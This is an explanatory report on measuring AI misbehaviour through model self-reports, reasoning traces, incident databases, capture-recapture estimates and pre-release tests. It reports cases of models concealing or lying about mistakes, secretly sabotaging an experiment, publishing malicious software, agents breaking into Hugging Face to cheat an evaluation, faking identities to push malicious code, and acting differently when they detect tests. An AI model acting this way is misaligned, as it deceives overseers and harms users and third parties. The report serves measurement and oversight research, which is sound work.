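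Without such training, models may keep quiet or lie. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects several cases from developers' own reports. An internal OpenAI model that could not get the county earnings data it needed gave nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances wrote notes for their own later use that included instructions to conceal mistakes. One note proposed being open only if someone asked. In a constructed scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs and disclosed it only when questioned. These cases show that a direct question sometimes gets an admission that the model's ordinary summary leaves out, but developers choose which cases to publish, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

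A model's admissions may also depend on who it is told will see them. In 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise that should have had no internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic's follow-up experiments found that the model was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. They don't give figures for the size of the effect. If it is general, a company will get fewer admissions from its agent when it asks for them in a form the agent associates with publication. The additional admissions made in private are not necessarily accurate, though, because telling a model that its answers are private could also lead it to confess to harm it did not do. Checking for this would require comparing the admissions with known cases.

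### Reasoning traces as accounts of motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators often read these traces to find out why a model did something. The reason affects the remedy. Anthropic, on its Alignment Science Blog, distinguishes between a model that failed to recognise a harm and one that recognised it and went ahead. Better information might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

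Lemieux and Abouzeid treat a trace as what sociologists call an account, an explanation someone gives for conduct that others question. An account is evidence of what someone said, but its truth needs separate support. An experiment cited by Dietz and colleagues supports their caution. Researchers slipped hints into questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time.

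The Mythos 5 case shows how a trace can mislead investigators. In the trace, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic cited such statements as part of its argument that the incidents were mainly operational failures. By September, its account of what the model had done was unchanged, but it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards the convenient belief that nothing was real.

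The same uncertainty applies to the attack on the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agents were looking for reference solutions to cheat in an evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents most often joined out of curiosity about how the scoring program worked and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the correct answer but believed that the scoring program also checked their method. All three organisations agree on which systems the agents broke into.

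Traces are therefore better evidence of acts than of motives, especially when they record commands that an investigator can check against other logs. Developers can also make the reasoning in traces less useful for monitoring by penalising models for what they write there. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which this happened, and compare it to offenders responding to the threat of punishment by hiding their crimes better.

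### How far the comparison with human offenders holds

Models, like people, give answers that favour themselves, and both seem to adjust their answers to who is listening. The content of the questions also matters for both. Early surveys of delinquency missed serious crime because they asked mostly about trivial acts, and questions about specific intentions predict a model's behaviour better than questions about personality. Criminologists improved their results a good deal by writing better questionnaires, but Contreras wrote one specifically for language models and still found almost no relation between the models' answers and their behaviour.

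The largest difference between people and language models is in what they know about their own behaviour. A teenager who reports five thefts is drawing on memory, which is why people could report most of the offences in their arrest records. A language model usually keeps no memory of earlier conversations, so it has had no chance to observe how often it oversteps. The generic-agent control suggests that it answers such questions from general knowledge about AI assistants.

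Copies of one agent are also less independent than human survey respondents. When 1,000 people answer a survey, their individual mistakes partly cancel out. But 1,000 copies of an agent share the same weights and the same training in how to describe themselves, so asking more copies reduces only the random part of the error. Developers can even train an agent directly until it describes itself as honest, a kind of control that lawmakers don't have over how people describe themselves.

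Models are easier to study than people in other ways. A researcher can give a model the full log of a task and ask about it immediately, which removes the problem of forgetting. The researcher can also ask the same question in many ways without earlier versions affecting the answers, or plant an overstep and see whether the model admits it. These advantages make the coding agent's admissions about individual tasks the most promising kind of self-report, as long as the company keeps checking them against oversteps it has found by other means.

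## What do incident logs record, and what do they miss?

Incident logs rely on somebody noticing that an AI system did harm and telling someone who keeps a record, rather than on a model's account of itself. As with crimes, some incidents are never recorded. The number missed is much larger for some kinds of harm than for others, so a log can make a common harm look rare.

### How an event reaches a public database

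*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six stages that an event must pass to enter an incident database. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's project files. The customer has to notice the loss (detection) and realise that the agent, not a colleague, caused it (attribution). Someone has to write down what happened and keep the record (recording). The record has to reach a person who reports it, such as a journalist (disclosure). The database then has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to fit its definition of an incident (scope).

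The losses at each stage compound. The table below applies invented pass rates to 10,000 self-driving car crashes and 10,000 unfair decisions by a credit-scoring system.

| Stage | Crashes that pass | Crashes left | Credit decisions that pass | Credit decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Attribution | 80% | 8,000 | 25% | 500 |
| Recording | 90% | 7,200 | 60% | 300 |
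| Disclosure | 75% | 5,400 | 20% | 60 |
| Capture | 50% | 2,700 | 50% | 30 |
| Scope | 100% | 2,700 | 90% | 27 |

The two harms are equally common, but the database contains 100 times as many crashes. Most events can be lost even if no single stage is very strict. If 60% passed at each of the six stages, fewer than 5% would reach the database.

The framework gives a similar example of a harm that incident logs are unlikely to record. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Logs are far more likely to record a case where an American chatbot says something shocking, the exchange goes viral and the company issues a statement.

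### Two ways of gathering cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, most of them news articles, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some run searches or set up alerts. Human editors then decide what to include. Their guide instructs them to check that the report concerns a specific event, that the harm would not have occurred without the AI system, and that the harm goes beyond ordinary friction.

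The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM gets its data from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.

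The two methods produce very different totals. In mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The gap can be wider for a particular topic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from a third public database called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AIID.

AIM's total is six times higher, but it includes duplicate entries and articles about general trends, so it is not a count of real events. Its software looks at four days of news at a time, so an article published a week after the event may create a second entry. The classification framework paper searched AIM for American cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After duplicates and general articles were removed, one individual case remained for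 2024 and three for 2025.

The AIID has the opposite problem, because a single entry can cover thousands of people. The same search found 2 matching entries for 2024, each with one person harmed, and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, so the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold while the number of entries rose sixfold. Nearly all of the estimated harms in 2025 came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

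#### Who writes about incidents, and who submits them

Both databases depend on what journalists choose to cover. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the AIID in March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them. They point out that the press favours surprising or controversial events, that only a small fraction of the incidents in the press reach the database, and that almost all the reports are in English. Large technology companies had built or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. This could be because their products do more harm, have more users, or get more press coverage.

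The interests and free time of a few people also affect what the database contains. Most submitters have sent in one report, while a handful have sent in hundreds, and the most active are current or former editors of the database. According to Richards and colleagues, one of these editors said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or they ran out of time. The database contains seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a product that police use to locate gunfire from sound. Richards and colleagues suggest that police technology may be prominent partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

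Companies contribute very little to incident logs. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have marked reports that contain a company's official response to an incident. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 marked reports and found that only five met the database's own definition of a response. The rest were mostly reactions from victims or legislators, or comments that a journalist had obtained.

### What counts as one incident

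A count also depends on how editors separate one incident from the next. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, so the incident has no definite start. It has no clear end either, because some families fell into severe financial trouble and many children went into foster care. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and the total could differ by thousands.

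If a popular chatbot invents facts in even a small share of conversations, that one fault can affect thousands of people. The AIID's editors proposed treating such cases as variants of a known incident when they have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. The editors then don't have to investigate each case, but a fault that affects ten people may add as much to the incident count as one that affects ten million.

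Some harms never take the form of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that an event must be harmful or nearly harmful to count as an incident in the AIID. Two years after the database opened, its review queue had filled with "issues" that did not meet this requirement, many of which concerned risks that had not yet led to any known harm.

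Harms that build up across society are even harder to record. A recommendation system might slightly reinforce inequality among millions of users without noticeably harming any one of them. Paeth and colleagues include such cases in the AI Incident Database (AIID), but say they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

A gradual harm is more likely to be recorded as an incident if it suddenly gets worse. *Whose Risks Count?* describes changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The outlets could measure the loss and knew when it began. If the same decline had taken ten years, it might never have made the news.

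### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of incidents in a log depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = occasions of use × harm per occasion × share of harms recorded

Suppose the number of recorded incidents triples in a year. This could mean that harm per use tripled, if people used AI as much as before and the same share of incidents was recorded. But the log would look the same if harm per use fell by a third while use tripled and the share of incidents recorded rose by half.

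*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. A rise in recorded deepfake incidents could mean that the threat is growing, that people have become better at detecting deepfakes, or that the media are paying more attention to them.

Measuring each topic's share of AI news removes the effect of overall growth in coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides AIM's data into 14 themes and tracks which ones are gaining or losing coverage relative to the others. But because shares always add up to 100%, a topic's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. If incidents involving privacy rise from 100 out of 500 to 150 out of 1,000, their share falls from 20% to 15% even though their number has grown by half.

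### Estimating the denominator

Self-driving cars are the main case where incident counts have a good denominator. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and the cars record their mileage, so anyone with the data can calculate crashes per million miles. A denominator is much harder to find for hiring. Santoro notes that almost all of the 500 largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

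Even with perfect data, people have to choose the denominator for an error rate. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers three options: every output the software produces, every recommendation a clinician responds to, or every patient visit during which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital has 10 harmful errors in a month with 1,000,000 outputs, 20,000 recommendations and 5,000 visits. The error rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 2,000 recommendations or 1 in 500 visits. If the hospital sets the software to check each patient twice as often in the background, the rate per output will halve even though patients are no safer.

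#### A worked example

The classification framework includes an attempt to estimate a denominator from public figures. The researchers asked in how many conversations about suicide or self-harm with American users a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They proceeded in four steps:

- They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
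- They assumed that 18% of these users were in the US and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to estimate the users of all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
- OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this figure to every chatbot and every month.
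- From OpenAI's published test results, they estimated that 60% of responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% |

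The number of undesirable responses rose by about two thirds, while their share of the conversations fell by almost half. An incident log could show only the rise in number.

On the same assumptions, the number of such conversations fell from roughly 140,000 a week in July 2025 to about 29,000 a week in December, a much larger change than the annual totals show. The researchers acknowledge that comparing two periods conceals changes within them.

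These are rough estimates. Other chatbots may have responded worse than ChatGPT. OpenAI based its results on deliberately challenging conversations, so the estimates of undesirable responses are too high if those conversations were harder to handle than typical ones. The researchers allowed for an error of up to a factor of two in each estimate of harm and 1.5 in each estimate of use. Their simulation gave a 59% probability that use had risen and the rate of harm had fallen, a 10% probability that the rate had risen, and a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive.

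The framework recommends giving no estimate when an expert's plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. The researchers could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't announce their attempts and many failed attacks go unreported.

Insurers need to know how often an AI system causes a loss before they can set a price for insuring against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use, and recommends that insurers build a shared database from public reports and their own customers' data. Insurance claims could reveal losses that the press never reports, but only those that a policy covers.

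### What developers' own records add

A developer can avoid several of the six stages. It has the transcripts, so it doesn't have to wait for a journalist to report an incident, and it knows how many times it ran the model. But it can record only the incidents its monitoring detects, and the public sees only those the developer discloses.

Suppose the company with the coding agent monitors 60% of tasks and its monitor catches half of the oversteps in them. Its log will contain 300 of the month's 1,000 oversteps. If it searches the same tasks again with a monitor that catches 90%, the count will rise to 540. No monitor can raise the count above 600, because the company keeps no transcripts of the other tasks.

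A developer's first count of incidents may be too low. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents, including Mythos 5's malicious package, in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anadolu Agency covered the first three in July, and Reuters covered the fourth in September, so the July total was one short. A total of four also doesn't show how common such incidents are unless we know how many exercises were run.

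Outsiders sometimes find events before the developer discloses them. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that AI agents had probed public data providers for vulnerabilities as early as March 2026, several months before the developers' disclosures that summer. The victim can also notice first. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its technical report on the incident.

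The Hugging Face attack also shows how much a count depends on what is counted as one incident. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, about 700 took part in the attack, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days. Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as one departure from a rule by one agent or one coordinated group, so the whole attack could count as one incident. They found 18 incidents in the public records of 2026 and warn that these cannot show how often such behaviour occurs, because they could study only incidents that had been disclosed.

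#### A report with a denominator

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a report that gives the number of evaluations as well as the number of incidents. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran 122 evaluations of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those evaluations.

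Of the 122 runs, 8.2% contained at least one unsanctioned action, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. There were 19 such actions in total, or about 16 per 100 runs. The second figure is higher because the affected runs averaged almost two actions each. A company deciding how often a person needs to step in would want the first figure, while one estimating total damage might prefer the second.

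The report also includes actions that did no harm. In one case, agents created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. A database limited to actual harm would omit this case, even though the agents' behaviour would have been the same if the maintainer had agreed.

The 8.2% rate applies only to the conditions of the test. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access during security evaluations, which is not how most people use these models. Multiplying the rate by the number of tasks customers run would therefore give a meaningless total.

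### What companies have to report

Laws that require companies to report incidents could bring to light events that journalists never hear about. The main duties in Europe and the US are narrow, according to the classification framework and *Whose Risks Count?*:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
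| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state government |
| US securities law | Companies registered with the securities regulator | Risks that matter to investors | The public |

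*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York will introduce a law similar to California's in 2027.

Most of the events described so far would probably fall outside the Californian law. A coding agent that deletes one customer's files does not cause a catastrophe, and neither does a single poor answer to a suicidal user, even if chatbots give millions of such answers. The attack on Hugging Face looks closer to what the law is meant to cover, because it involved a security breach and agents acting outside their developer's control. The EU's duties apply to more companies, but the classification framework criticises the EU's definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would consider serious.

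The public may learn little even from the incidents that companies report. Reports under the EU act go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California does not require publication either. The EU also requires companies to collect and analyse data about how their systems perform in use, but does not specify a method, so two companies could calculate different rates from the same events.

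Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that California's law creates a hotline for reports from the public. They also count China and South Korea among the places with mandatory reporting in November 2025, whereas the classification framework includes only the EU and the two American states. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since China's rules require companies to report "illegal content", which is not the same as harm.

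Penalties can make people less willing to report incidents. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that a single reporting system rarely serves both to learn from mistakes and to punish them. Their model for voluntary reporting is the American aviation system, which the regulator handed to NASA to run. NASA does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. An AI company that expects a fine has a reason to interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as possible. If mandatory reports fall, regulators need to find out whether there were fewer incidents or whether companies interpreted the definition more narrowly.

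The law requires companies to report only what matters to investors in their securities filings, and these filings often omit the types of risk that appear in incident logs. *Whose Risks Count?* compares 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk in its filings before the incident or in the first filing after it. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

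### Asking people whether AI has harmed them

Some harms are too private or too common to show up in incident reports, so researchers have to ask people about them directly, as criminologists did with victims of crime.

Surveys can already help supply the denominator for a rate of harm. The classification framework cites an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI for mental health support at least once a week. If researchers also asked these people whether a chatbot had ever made them feel worse, they could calculate a rate among those at risk instead of among all adults.

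A good survey would also show how many harms never reach a log. Suppose 200 people describe a harm, 40 of them told the company, and 2 spoke to a journalist. The company's records then contain at most 20% of these harms, and news-based databases at most 1%. If complaints to the company double the next year, a second survey could show whether harm became more common or people became more willing to complain.

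When a harm is rare, false positives in a survey can outnumber real cases, as they can with automated graders, because some respondents will misunderstand the question or blame AI for something it didn't do. Asking respondents to describe what happened would remove many of these false positives, as it did in surveys of delinquency.

Surveys also miss people who don't know that AI harmed them. Someone who is refused credit may never learn that an algorithm made the decision. A survey about chatbots and suicide cannot include the people who died.

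### Estimating what two lists miss

If two organisations keep separate lists of incidents, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the two organisations miss incidents independently, just as the same reasoning applied to two graders assumes that they make mistakes independently.

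Suppose list A contains 300 incidents, list B contains 200, and 60 are on both. List A includes 60 of the 200 incidents on list B, or 30%. If list A is equally good at finding incidents that are not on list B, its 300 incidents are 30% of the total, so there are 1,000 altogether:

estimated total = (incidents on A × incidents on B) / incidents on both

The two lists together contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, which leaves 560 of the estimated 1,000 unrecorded. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be between about 800 and 1,200.

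The estimate also depends on matching the lists correctly. If a researcher fails to recognise 15 of the shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the overlap falls to 45 and the estimate rises to 1,333.

#### When both lists come from the same news

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for the AIID and AIM because both rely on news articles.

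Suppose again that there are 1,000 incidents, but only 200 of them make the news. List A includes 90% of these and 15% of the other 800, which comes to 180 + 120 = 300. List B includes 80% of the incidents in the news and 5% of the others, or 160 + 40 = 200. The lists are as long as before, but they now share many more incidents:

| | In the news | Not in the news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
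| List A | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| List B | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| On both lists | 144 | 6 | 150 |

The formula now gives 300 × 200 / 150, or 400 incidents. The lists contain 350 different incidents between them, so the researcher will think only 50 are missing when 650 are. The lists look nearly complete because they overlap so much, but the overlap is mostly due to their editors reading the same newspapers.

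If the researcher knows which incidents made the news, they can solve the problem by applying the formula to each group separately. This gives 180 × 160 / 144 = 200 for incidents that made the news and 120 × 40 / 6 = 800 for those that didn't. But the second estimate is based on only six shared incidents. It would be 686 with seven and 960 with five.

The estimate can also be too high if the two lists share few incidents because one covers only English-language news and the other only Spanish-language news.

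In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) estimated how many deaths at sea were missing from the records. They grouped the sources for each incident into international organisations, governments, charities and the media. These sources are not independent, because a newspaper may repeat a government press release. Their statistical model allows for such links and for changes in reporting over time.

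One database contained 1,562 deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025. The estimated true number was between 2,170 and 2,952, so the database covered 53% to 72% of incidents. It covered a larger share of the deaths, 62% to 81%, because incidents with more deaths were more likely to be recorded. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a database will make the average incident look more severe than it is and miss many small ones that add up to a large total.

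No analysis of the overlap between lists can count harms that had no chance of appearing on any of them. If an unfair algorithm disadvantages another 500 people who never find out, the lists, their overlap and the estimate all stay the same.

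## Do tests before release predict how often a model misbehaves in use?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has used it, so it has no incident logs or real transcripts to go on. It tests the model instead and treats the results as a proxy for what the model will do later. Suppose the invented coding agent does three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Tasks per month | Rate of overstepping | Oversteps per month |
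|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 900,000 | 0.01% | 90 |
| Changes to settings | 90,000 | 0.6% | 540 |
| Clean-ups of old files | 10,000 | 3.7% | 370 |

The overall rate is 0.1%. A test can get this wrong in three ways:

- Narrow coverage. A test that leaves out clean-ups but otherwise matches real use gives a rate of 0.064%.
- Prompts chosen to provoke failure. A test with equal numbers of all three tasks gives 1.4%, about 14 times the real rate.
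- Evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the agent oversteps a fifth as often when it recognises a test, even a test with the right mix of tasks gives 0.02%.

A test with the wrong mix of tasks can also show the wrong direction of change. Suppose an update halves the rate of overstepping on clean-ups and doubles it on settings. The rate in the equal-numbers test falls by 29%, while the number of oversteps in real use rises by 36%. The company could correct this by weighting each kind of task by its share of real use, but weighting can't correct for tasks the test left out or for an agent that behaves differently when tested.

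### Narrow coverage

A benchmark built from real conversations can still have gaps in coverage. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of WildBench, which is drawn from over a million real chatbot logs. WildBench includes conversation histories of five turns but scores only a single response, so it can't measure how a model's behaviour develops over a conversation.

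Some harm also depends on what people do with a system's output. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports that, in incidents involving children, harm occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance and problems with the setting than alongside defects in the model, although the researchers who coded the causes agreed only moderately with one another. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. A test of the detector would have counted this as one false alarm, but it became serious because nobody had to check the alarm before the police responded.

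### Prompts chosen to provoke failure

Developers often test with difficult prompts because ordinary ones rarely produce a failure. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, for example, reuse prompts from real conversations in which a model misbehaved. Williams and colleagues list the results alongside rates from real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 21.0% of the prompts about harassment and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, graders flagged 63 of every 100,000 assistant turns for harassment and 110 for sexual content. The test rates are far higher, as expected, but they also wrongly rank harassment as more common than sexual content.

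Four successive models all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the test for extremism, so the test could not distinguish between them. In real use, the failure rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

Choosing prompts because a model failed on them can also make its successor look better than it is. Suppose an old coding agent oversteps at random in 30% of its attempts at certain tasks, and the company collects only the attempts in which it overstepped. If the old agent tried those tasks again, it would overstep in about 30% of them. A new agent that also oversteps in 30% is no better on these tasks, but the company may think it has removed most of the problem because the old agent overstepped in every collected attempt. The company should therefore rerun both agents.

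### Can models recognise a test?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test. Of these, 413 did and 333 came from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

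Williams and colleagues found a larger difference when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

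*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about a transcript doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while doing the task. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, assuming models answer honestly.

Researchers can instead search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such counts a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing this down.

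*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models write with their internal activity. In every model, a simple statistical classifier could use that activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a grader found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test. The classifier's scores also had little relation to which responses the grader flagged.

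The share of responses that appear to mention a test depends heavily on the grader's instructions. On a scale from 0 to 3, the grader gave a score above zero to about 3% to 6% of responses from the trained versions of two of the models. When Heidari and colleagues had the same kinds of response scored from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% scored above zero. Figures from studies that use different scales may therefore not be comparable.

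### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested and measure the effect on its behaviour. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features linked to being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, this made the model more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* notes that the features were also linked to fictional content and machine-generated text, so suppressing them may have changed more than the model's belief that it was being tested.

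Other experiments, several of which Heidari and colleagues review, found effects of different sizes. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that remarks about being tested had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about a test reduced covert misbehaviour.

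A model can also act on knowledge of tests without mentioning it. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about how evaluators design tests. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks, although they never wrote that they were being tested.

Many models may recognise tests and still behave much the same. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that tested whether models comply with requests at different rates when they think someone is observing them. The rates differed by more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models.

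Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to a model's belief that the test concerns its capabilities. A model may also do something harmful because it thinks the situation isn't real, as Claude Mythos 5 may have done when it published a malicious package. Developers therefore can't assume that a model misbehaves more often in use than in tests.

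One remedy may be to make a model act during tests as if it were in real use. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a particular kind of annotation to its code more often in tests than in real use. They then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it would in use. They could verify this because they had created the difference. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance how it would behave if it did not recognise the test.

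### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid all three problems by testing new models on real conversations. The method that Williams and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. They randomly select points in recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to the user's latest message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
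4. Graders check the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share they flag becomes the forecast of the rate in real use.
5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

For example, if users often ask ChatGPT to check facts online, the simulation will contain many such requests without anyone having to think of them. The simulation covers only one response per conversation, so it may miss misbehaviour that develops as the user and the new model react to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

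The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and all use through the API, the interface developers use to build products on a model. The results therefore don't apply to the use of ChatGPT as a whole.

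GPT-5.2 rarely identified the simulated conversations as tests. It recognised tests, reasoned about them and reasoned about oversight, each at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with later rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which measures differences as ratios. In the 13 cases where the rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts tests. Across all kinds of misbehaviour with changes this large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

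For GPT-5.4, they also compared the forecasts with a very simple alternative, which was to assume that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall (p = 0.66). Some of its forecasts were very good and others were badly wrong:

| Misbehaviour (rate per 100,000 turns) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
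|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the simple alternative missed. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off browser calculations as searches, was 21 times too low. That error and the one for fabricated facts are large enough to explain why the simulation did no better than the simple alternative overall. It did do better on the other 18 categories taken together, but a company can't know in advance which forecasts to leave out.

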